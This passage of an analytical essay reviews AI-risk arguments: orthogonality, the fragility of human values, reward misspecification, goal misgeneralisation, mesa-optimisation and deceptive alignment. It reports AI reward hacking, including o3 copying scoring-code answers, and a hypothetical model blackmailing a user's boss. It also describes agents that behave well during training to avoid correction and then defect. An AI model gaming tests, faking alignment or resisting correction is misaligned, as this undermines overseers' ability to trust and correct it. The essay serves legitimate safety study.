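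Some philosophers have tried to show that morality does bind every agent. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires all agents to respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth started from the fact that an agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue anything. But an AI could recognise that it needs electricity and computers without claiming a right to them. If it claims no right for itself, consistency does not require it to grant one to others.

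Yudkowsky argues that a moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser calculates how many paperclips an action would produce and never considers whether the action is right. It therefore does not disagree with us about morality, and its behaviour is no more evidence about morality than a calculator's. The thesis conflicts only with the stronger view that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that has it. One could defend that view by insisting that the machine does not truly understand morality, even if it perfectly predicts everything people will say about right and wrong. But the machine would be no less dangerous under that description.

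Häggström is more cautious. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, so paperclips would never have been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible, which the Tall Order would rule out.

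Even a machine that found and followed the true morality might not be safe for people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that if morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

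If p is the probability that the Tall Order is true, r the risk of catastrophe if it is false and q the risk if it is true, then the total risk is:

(1 − p) × r + p × q

If p is one in eight, seven-eighths of r remains even if q is zero. The moral realist's objection is therefore a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, by an amount that depends on how likely the whole combination seems. It would justify complacency only for someone nearly certain of all three parts.

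### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on Bostrom's narrow meaning of "intelligence" but deny that it can then support an argument for catastrophe. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first premise seems to require general intelligence of the kind humans have, but more of it, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

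Müller and Cannon imagine a descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go better than any human. An ordinary game-playing program threatens nobody because it knows nothing outside its board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and recognize, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. According to the risk argument, it can think these things, and also that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently never that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the other thoughts but not this one. Humans who can think this broadly also reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

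Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is the only kind the argument needs. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any change by the goal it already has, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. A paperclip maximiser would therefore usually keep its goal. One exception is that a stronger AI might offer to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine changed its goal, in which case changing would be the best way to get paperclips.

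He also thinks that the list of forbidden thoughts is ambiguous. The Go player can consider whether killing all humans is bad, but whether it agrees depends on what "bad" means. If the word means "leading to fewer victories at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal, and a more intelligent machine will reject it more confidently, as it would any false claim. If the word refers to suffering, the machine can agree and carry on, since it does not care about suffering.

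This answers the charge that the argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence". An agent can have general intelligence, examine its goals as thoroughly as any philosopher and still judge them by a standard that nobody else would choose. But Häggström's account of reflection assumes an agent that already has one definite final goal. He attributes people's changes of goal to confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained system could be similarly confused, and its present goals might then not survive reflection. This possibility weakens predictions that the system would pursue a single goal, but it gives little reassurance because the goals it would adopt instead are just as uncertain. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be mistaken, and that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

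### Goals and abilities that develop together

Häggström also describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested. An agent's goals may change as it learns and reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent can settle on almost any goals, and if the Tall Order is right, agents always end up with the same goals, whatever goals they start with. There might instead be a moderate number of sets of goals on which an agent can settle. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goals, and would need to give it initial goals that would drift towards a good set.

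In *The obliqueness thesis*, AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both orthogonality and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her own view, "obliqueness", is that goals and intelligence are partly dependent. She thinks agents do not divide neatly into values that intelligence leaves unchanged and beliefs that it steadily improves. A commenter under the post, apparently Taylor, describes goals and intelligence as "Oblique and probably nearly Diagonal" but admits that the meaning of "nearly" is unclear.

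Suppose someone's greatest wish is to save souls, and she then learns enough about the brain to doubt that souls exist. She has to decide what her wish now amounts to, and she can't work that out from the original wish. Her new knowledge has changed her goal, but nobody could have predicted how from that knowledge alone. If artificial agents develop like this, it is too simple to assume that their goals stay fixed as their intelligence grows. Taylor's view still largely allows that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, however, and it can't provide a better forecast of agents' goals until someone can say which way those goals tend to change and how strongly.

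*Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post, summarises an argument by a writer called Beren that a system able to serve any goal equally well must give up the shortcuts a specialised system can learn for recurring situations. Beren concludes that full orthogonality is one end of a trade-off and not the normal case. This is a good objection to the idea that developers will build one all-purpose intellect and then give it a goal. It is weaker against a collection of specialised systems, each with a different goal and shortcuts to match.

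Garfinkel makes the most practical objection of this group, which is that making a system capable and making it behave well are partly the same work. Developers do not build an intelligent system and then choose its goal, because the same rewards shape what a system can do and what it tends to do. If so, the independence of goals and intelligence on Bostrom's graph is a poor guide to the systems developers build.

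Garfinkel's point counts against the forecast, but not against the possibility of combining great ability with almost any goal, because abilities and goals that develop together can still develop in many combinations. The procedure that trains a program to win at Go would train it to lose if someone reversed the reward, and a program that excelled at losing would have to understand the board just as well. His point does make it unlikely that a system with great ability would have a goal unrelated to anything in its training. This is reassuring only to the extent that the rewards match what people want, including in situations that the training did not cover.

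### Language models without drives

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, so natural selection has given them drives, such as the thirst that makes an animal search for water. A language model does not need to maintain itself in this way. Developers select it for usefulness and users supply its goals in their prompts, so in his view it has no motive to preserve itself or dominate anyone.

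Even if models lack drives of their own, this doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. A system that writes a love poem for one user and a tax guide for the next is applying the same intelligence to different goals, which is roughly what one would expect if the thesis is true. The lack of a built-in drive to survive is more relevant to instrumental convergence, but even there Bostrom's claim was about survival as a means to other ends.

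Heylighen also argues that an intelligent system needs values to narrow down its options, because evaluating them all would take too much computation. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words. No machine could evaluate them all against a separate measure of value, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly all of them. Language models do this by choosing plausible continuations, and they learn what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. Heylighen therefore thinks that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that plausible.

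Heylighen is right that an intelligent system needs some way to tell what is relevant, but relevance to a goal need not be moral. A doctor and a poisoner pay attention to the same facts about doses. Chess programs handle the enormous number of possible move sequences by concentrating on moves that seem likely to lead to a win, and human welfare plays no part in the selection. Heylighen partly answers this objection by doubting that shortcuts developed for one kind of problem carry over to others. A broadly competent system may well need a broad stock of values to guide its attention, but he does not show that those values must be morally good.

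Some of his examples also weaken his argument. He accepts that criminals may ask a model for help with bombs or break-ins, that developers must train it to refuse, and that users can get around the refusals. If knowledge and good values were inseparable in these systems, a model that lost its good values would also lose its competence. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He proposes further training as the remedy, which may work, but a model that needs it has already chosen unethical means to an end.

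Heylighen makes a better case against the forecast. The early picture of a machine with a single arbitrary goal does not describe language models well, and training on human writing could make benevolent behaviour easier to produce than paperclip-maximising, rather than equally easy.

### A rebuttal without a forecast

Recent defenders claim less for the thesis than many of its early readers did. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean roughly that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. Training a system to be very good at reaching its ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective good, or that it will dislike power. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the thesis to argue against the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data.

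Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the thesis matters: it is possible to build a nice AI, and it is possible to try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. He also says the thesis does not predict whether any researcher will want to build a paperclip maximiser. On this reading, the thesis counts equally against the view that every AI must end up caring only for its own survival and the view that every AI must end up good.

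*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes the claim about possibility as so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. That would be fair if everyone accepted the claim, but some people still expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be moral, as Yudkowsky did in the 1990s, and the thesis is a sound reply to them. Armstrong concluded that the only way to know what a particular machine will pursue is to find out what its goals are or find a way to give it the right ones.

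## Complex human values and the difficulty of stating them

If intelligence does not produce good goals by itself, the people who build a machine have to supply them. In blog posts between 2007 and 2009, long before any machine could sensibly discuss right and wrong, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why this is hard. Human values are complex, meaning that no short rule captures them. They are also fragile, meaning that a goal which leaves out one important part of them can lead to a future with almost nothing of value.

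### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky used an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump to argue that human values are complex. It contains a time machine that can reset time after unwanted outcomes, and the user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If outcome o ordinarily has probability P(o) and is followed by a reset with probability r(o), its new probability is proportional to P(o) × (1 − r(o)). A fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails will land tails 99 times in 100.

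The device has no mind and does not understand English. Its user is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. He holds up her photograph so the scanners can find her, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the goal because it carries her far from the centre.

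Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for the fire, but some invented ones show why the explosion wins.

| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Probability of no reset | Probability with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | about 99% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Someone carries her out | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

The rescue starts out a hundred times more likely than the explosion but ends up ten times less likely, because the explosion moves her much farther. With less pressure on the outcome, such that the explosion was only ten times more likely than the rescue to escape a reset, the rescue would still be ten times more likely overall. A crude goal that works in a weak system can therefore fail in a strong one.

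The user could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, which almost certainly triggers a reset if pressed. This makes it very unlikely that anyone will press it, and in the story a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button.

The son in Yudkowsky's example wanted his mother to live, but he also cared about her health and her state of mind. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky asks whether he would also accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. The Kolmogorov complexity of all the judgements a person would make is the length of the shortest complete description of them. Yudkowsky thought this length was finite but large, and concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than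 an entire human morality."

The example shows only that a single measure and a list of prohibitions both fail under a very strong search. It doesn't show how much detail a safe rescue would need, and a device restricted to what firefighters normally do would probably need much less than a whole morality.

### Losing one part

The fragility claim comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He would have welcomed a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thought an arbitrary goal system would produce something dull instead.

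Yudkowsky's main example was boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, would settle for the feeling. He also imagined a machine that made real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this was possible. He added that losing some other values would do less damage.

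Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave humans a taste for novelty for its own sake, and that most other intelligent agents would have no use for it. In his view, an efficient agent explores only while it is likely to find something better, and then repeats the best option it has found.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, Yudkowsky put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He added that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these few. This fits awkwardly with his demand that the future inherit human values in detail, because it suggests that a few features account for much of the value. He would presumably answer that each word covers a lot of detail, such as the fact that human boredom does not extend to breathing.

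Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some human values combine more like a product than a sum. If the value of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one part would reduce it by a tenth, but if it were the product of ten parts, reducing any one of them to zero would leave nothing.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to give machines values without writing them down. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines, so that those machines were rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

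Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted an objection Yudkowsky had made on a mailing list the day before. Yudkowsky argued that a euphoria-producing drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

In the 2006 draft of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley-faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the problem applied generally to learning from labelled examples and from reward, so Hibbard could not escape it by appealing to a better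 algorithm. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that labeled examples alone don't determine which category a machine learns. A machine can easily tell two images apart, but it also has to decide which of them counts as a smile. Suppose its trainers label pictures of human smiles as positive and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as negative. A category that includes molecular smiley-faces fits these labels as well as one that excludes them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Which division a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalize from examples in one way rather than another.

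He illustrated this with a story that he warned might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. It failed when the Pentagon tried it, because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

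*Magical Categories* also objects that smiles are the wrong thing to reward, even if a machine learns exactly which human expressions are smiles. Such a machine might pursue them by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard came close to this second objection himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that his machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and called it moot now that he had admitted the real error. Later that year, according to his personal web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he won the Singularity Institute's prize for a paper on AI safety and became a research associate there.

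Hibbard was right that a very capable machine could tell a cartoon from a face, but that ability does not determine what the machine would pursue. His own correction describes a machine that correctly recognises satisfaction but produces it in a way nobody wanted.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the stated criteria of a goal while violating the intentions of the people who wrote it. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their facial muscles into smiles. If the programmers forbid interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom considered the objection that a superintelligence would know that nobody meant this. He replied that it might, but its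 goal would be to do what the programmers had written down, and what they meant would matter to it only as a means to that goal.

### Understanding and caring

The smile examples run together three problems, and progress on one of them need not solve the others.

- *Specification.* Somebody has to produce a rule, a function or a set of examples that ranks outcomes roughly as people would.
- *Understanding.* The system has to be able to predict what people want and what they would object to.
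- *Motivation.* The system has to act on that knowledge.

A confidence trickster understands his victims' wishes but does not serve them. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a different comparison in its 2017 research agenda, noting that people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

The most visible progress on understanding has come from large language models. A person who asks one for help getting his mother out of a burning building will get ordinary advice about calling the fire brigade. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that such models also represent progress on specification, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before.

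Barnett's claim concerned an explicit function that can report how good or bad any outcome is, and he did not accuse them of predicting that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. A machine that understands people might still lie about its conclusions or withhold them, so its understanding alone does not give anyone a function they can use. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people intended, even where their literal words differed. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. He thought this removed one of two difficulties that MIRI had emphasised, though he did not claim it would make a machine care about good outcomes.

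In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes, denying that he or MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the essay's example is not even about an AI. Complexity matters to the larger argument because of what it implies about the goal a machine must have. His colleague Nate Soares, in a passage that Barnett quotes, likewise wrote that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful intellect at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part.

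On this view, complexity makes the motivation problem worse, because a goal with many necessary details will not get into a system by luck, as one that takes very little information to state might. Barnett's supporters can answer with Carlsmith's point that a model that already represents human values may need little extra capacity to pursue them, though it may also need little to pursue anything else it represents.

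Developers could always ask a person for moral judgements, but they can build a model's judgements into the training and checking of another system and consult them millions of times. This is useful as long as the judgements stay accurate when a more powerful system is looking for plans that the model will judge acceptable.

The early texts support Yudkowsky on understanding. The Outcome Pump fails because of the goal its user enters, and he concludes that a safe genie would have to share the user's values. MIRI's 2017 agenda states that a system's makers must build it to pursue the intended goals, not just work them out. Bostrom makes the same distinction in his answer about the superintelligence that knows what its programmers meant.

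They also support Barnett on specification. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that novices think of Friendly AI as a problem of coercion, and that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which he thought no set of training examples could fully mark out. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had also expected machines to master language much later than they did.

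The claim that the argument was always about whether a machine would care about human values correctly answers people who think Yudkowsky predicted a machine with no common sense. But it oversimplifies the history, because he and his colleagues also treated conveying the content of those values as a serious difficulty. Language models have reduced that difficulty, though how much depends partly on how good the judgements have to be. Barnett thinks average human judgement is a fair standard, and cites Yudkowsky's later statement that he was not asking for perfect alignment, only for a machine that would not kill everyone. The opposing view is that ordinary judgement suffices for ordinary plans, but a far more powerful system would find options on which nobody has tested its judgement.

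### Noses and small errors

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, objected to the fragility claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive the complete removal of one component, but imply little about smaller errors. One could just as well call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks right. Yet systems that learned from photographs produce convincing faces, almost never without noses, although nobody gave them a rule for what a face is. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from a large amount of data is less likely to make that kind of mistake.

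In a product of ten parts, for example, setting one part to zero destroys all the value, but if every part falls 5% short, about 60% remains (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Grace also observed that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. The acceptable values therefore form a region rather than a single point. A system is acceptable as long as its values are close enough to the ones its trainers intended to fall inside that region, and more training data should bring them closer. She could not think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and she asked whether anyone really expected disaster from a machine that valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy.

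She made an exception for deceptive alignment. If a system only pretended to have the intended values, as Carlsmith's schemers do, d could be any size.

Producing typical faces is also different from searching for whatever scores highest as a face. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that a well-trained image classifier would label with high confidence. They found some that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that the network labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The network was accurate on ordinary photographs, but the search led to images very unlike them. Learned values could fail in the same way if a powerful system searched for whatever satisfied them best. Grace's objection is therefore strongest for systems that behave like the examples they learned from, and weaker for anything close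 to a maximiser. It does show that "a slightly inaccurate copy ruins everything" doesn't simply follow from "one missing value ruins everything".

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Developers no longer try to write human values into a program, but they still have to choose what to reward during training. Reward misspecification, the modern form of the early worry, occurs when the reward differs from what the developers want. A human rater may prefer a wrong answer that sounds right over a correct one. For programming tasks, developers often reward code that passes automatic tests, which a model can sometimes do by altering the tests or writing code that recognises them.

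Suppose that an honest attempt at a task passes 40% of the time and cheating passes 90% of the time. If the reward depends only on passing, cheating is rewarded more than twice as often, and training will make it more common. If a monitor catches a fraction c of the cheating, and cheating that is caught gets no reward, then cheating is rewarded 0.9 × (1 − c) of the time, which is less than 40% only if c is above about 56%. On a harder task, where an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 94% of the cheating. These figures are invented, but in general, harder tasks need better monitoring.

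METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported many cases of such cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. In a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program, but it instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that.

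METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This small test of one model's answers does not establish what o3 represented while it was working, but the model's behaviour is hard to explain as a failure to understand the request. The result supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it, though the harm was a false score, far less than the galaxy of smiley-faces in his example. The test does not identify the cause. A system can learn an unintended goal even from a correct reward (goal misgeneralisation), and cheating that training has rewarded may spread to other behaviour.

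Cheating also makes a system's abilities harder to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR reported that cheating had affected its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks that take people ten hours each, and cheats on 20 of those 60. If the evaluators count the cheating as success, the model passes 60%, and its horizon is longer than ten hours. If they count it as failure, the model passes 40%, and its horizon is shorter than ten hours. If they discard those attempts, the model passes 40 of the remaining 80, and its horizon is exactly ten hours. Evaluators can't tell from any of these results how many of the 20 tasks the model could have completed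 honestly.

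## Goals that come from training rather than from programmers

The early arguments pictured a machine whose programmers wrote in its goal, and the danger lay in what they wrote. A trained network instead acquires any goals it has as a by-product of selection for high scores, and even a correct reward does not determine which goals it will learn. Later authors therefore ask which goals training tends to produce.

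In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe two game-playing programs that learned behaviour their developers did not intend. In the first case, developers chose the wrong reward for a boat-racing program. They rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. In the second, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a program to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places without monsters. Here the reward was right, but the program had learned a different goal from it, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

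### Optimisers inside trained networks

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) how a network could develop a goal that nobody gave it. They define an "optimiser" as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on some objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers generally don't perform this kind of search either.

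A training procedure is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well. The network it finds might be one too, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Programmers choose the base optimiser's objective, usually a reward, but the network's own objective is whatever the procedure happened to find that produced good scores. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the network's objective match the base objective.

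Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, an agent that tries to reach doors earns the same reward as one that tries to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy calculation to show why training might favour a network that searches. A task comes in N different situations, each of which needs its own strategy. The training procedure has P bits of selection to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that can do x bits of searching by itself, which costs f(x). The total selection applied in each situation is then:

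(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it is in. If each bit of search takes 100 bits of tuning to build (an invented figure), building search is the better use of tuning once there are more than 100 situations. A system that acts in the real world will meet far more than that.

The calculation rests on simplifications that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable. They also noted, on the other side, that a few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that a penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules over search. They were sure that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but did not know whether later ones would. They contributed a reason why a goal-directed agent might appear even if its makers had not set out to build one. The early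 case had not needed this reason because it assumed such an agent from the start.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

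Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a loss of ability, such as forgetting how to jump, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

An agent's score may not show whether it learned to seek the coin, since a coin often lies along its route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its slightly higher score could have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

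Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the failure. They rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. They trained another agent in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to treat keys as the goal rather than a means to the reward, gathering all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

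More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to become harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. To rule out a rival goal that is easier to learn, the training has to include a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions. If the intended goal takes b bits to describe, it has up to 2^b rivals with shorter descriptions, about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. One situation can eliminate many rivals, so developers may need far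 fewer situations than there are rivals, but they still have to think of the right ones.

### From the treacherous turn to deceptive alignment

The fault in CoinRun is obvious once somebody moves the coin. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a case in which testing would not reveal such a fault. A machine with the wrong goal behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to prevent this, it stops cooperating. He called this the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky and colleagues had raised the same possibility in their 2010 paper.

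Bostrom's scenario starts with a machine that already has the wrong goal and understands its position. Hubinger and colleagues asked how training could produce such a machine and then fail to correct it. They named the result deceptive alignment and illustrated it with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Its trainers reward it for going to corner A, but its goal has become corner B. The agent will make five runs. The first two are training, and if it goes to B in either of them, the trainers will change its goal to A. After those two runs, nobody will change its goal. The agent reaches B only once if it goes there straight away, but three times if it goes to A in both training runs and then to B.

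The example works only under three conditions, which Hubinger and colleagues think deceptive alignment requires in general.

1. *The goal extends beyond the next change to the weights.* If the agent cares only about the present run, it will go to B at once and the trainers will correct it.
2. *The system understands that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.* Without this knowledge, the agent has no reason to hold back.
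3. *The system expects the threat of modification to end.* If the training runs went on for ever, an agent that held back would never reach B.

These conditions replace a general suspicion about clever machines with claims that researchers can investigate separately. The second is fairly easy to imagine in a language model, whose training data may include a lot of text about how developers train such models. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure of the first, saying it was unclear when training would encourage such a long-term goal. They thought this was most likely when the task itself required planning across several episodes.

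If all three conditions hold, further training may not help, because the reward does hardly anything to change the goal of a system that perfectly imitates the desired behavior. Hubinger and colleagues described two better outcomes of long training. The procedure might adjust the network's goal until it matches the base objective, or make the goal refer to the network's own understanding of that objective. They did not claim to know which of the three outcomes was most likely.

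*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, tested something close to the second condition. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents about how its work would be graded. In the first copy's documents, the grader favoured one style of programming and the company's leadership favoured another. The second copy's documents reversed the two. They measured how much more often the first copy used the first style than the second copy did. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

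The researchers repeated this with successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gap in comparisons that left the grader out stayed near zero. On two tests of honesty, the late version's answers also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers checked their method on a different model, measuring it before and after training that had taught it to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 points to 86.

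Such a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish between the two. The study is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to act on what it believes the grader rewards, but it does not show that the model has a goal beyond the task at hand.

### The comparison with evolution

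People who worry about learned goals often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who care about food and love, use contraception, and sometimes choose to have no children. Langosco and colleagues point out that a goal such as eating rich food is simpler to pursue than maximising one's descendants and is rewarded much more often, so a creature with limited experience may leave more descendants by pursuing the simpler goal.

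Hubinger and colleagues also used the comparison, but added in a footnote that they did not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny". They offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen.

Quintin Pope, who with Nora Belrose rejected the counting argument, is a prominent critic of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" in the title of his post *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In October 2023 he debated the issue with Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's views. In the recording, which Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope says that developers had probably already solved most of the alignment problem by training models on human feedback and examples of human behaviour. He allows that unknown facts about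 machine learning could still make alignment very hard.

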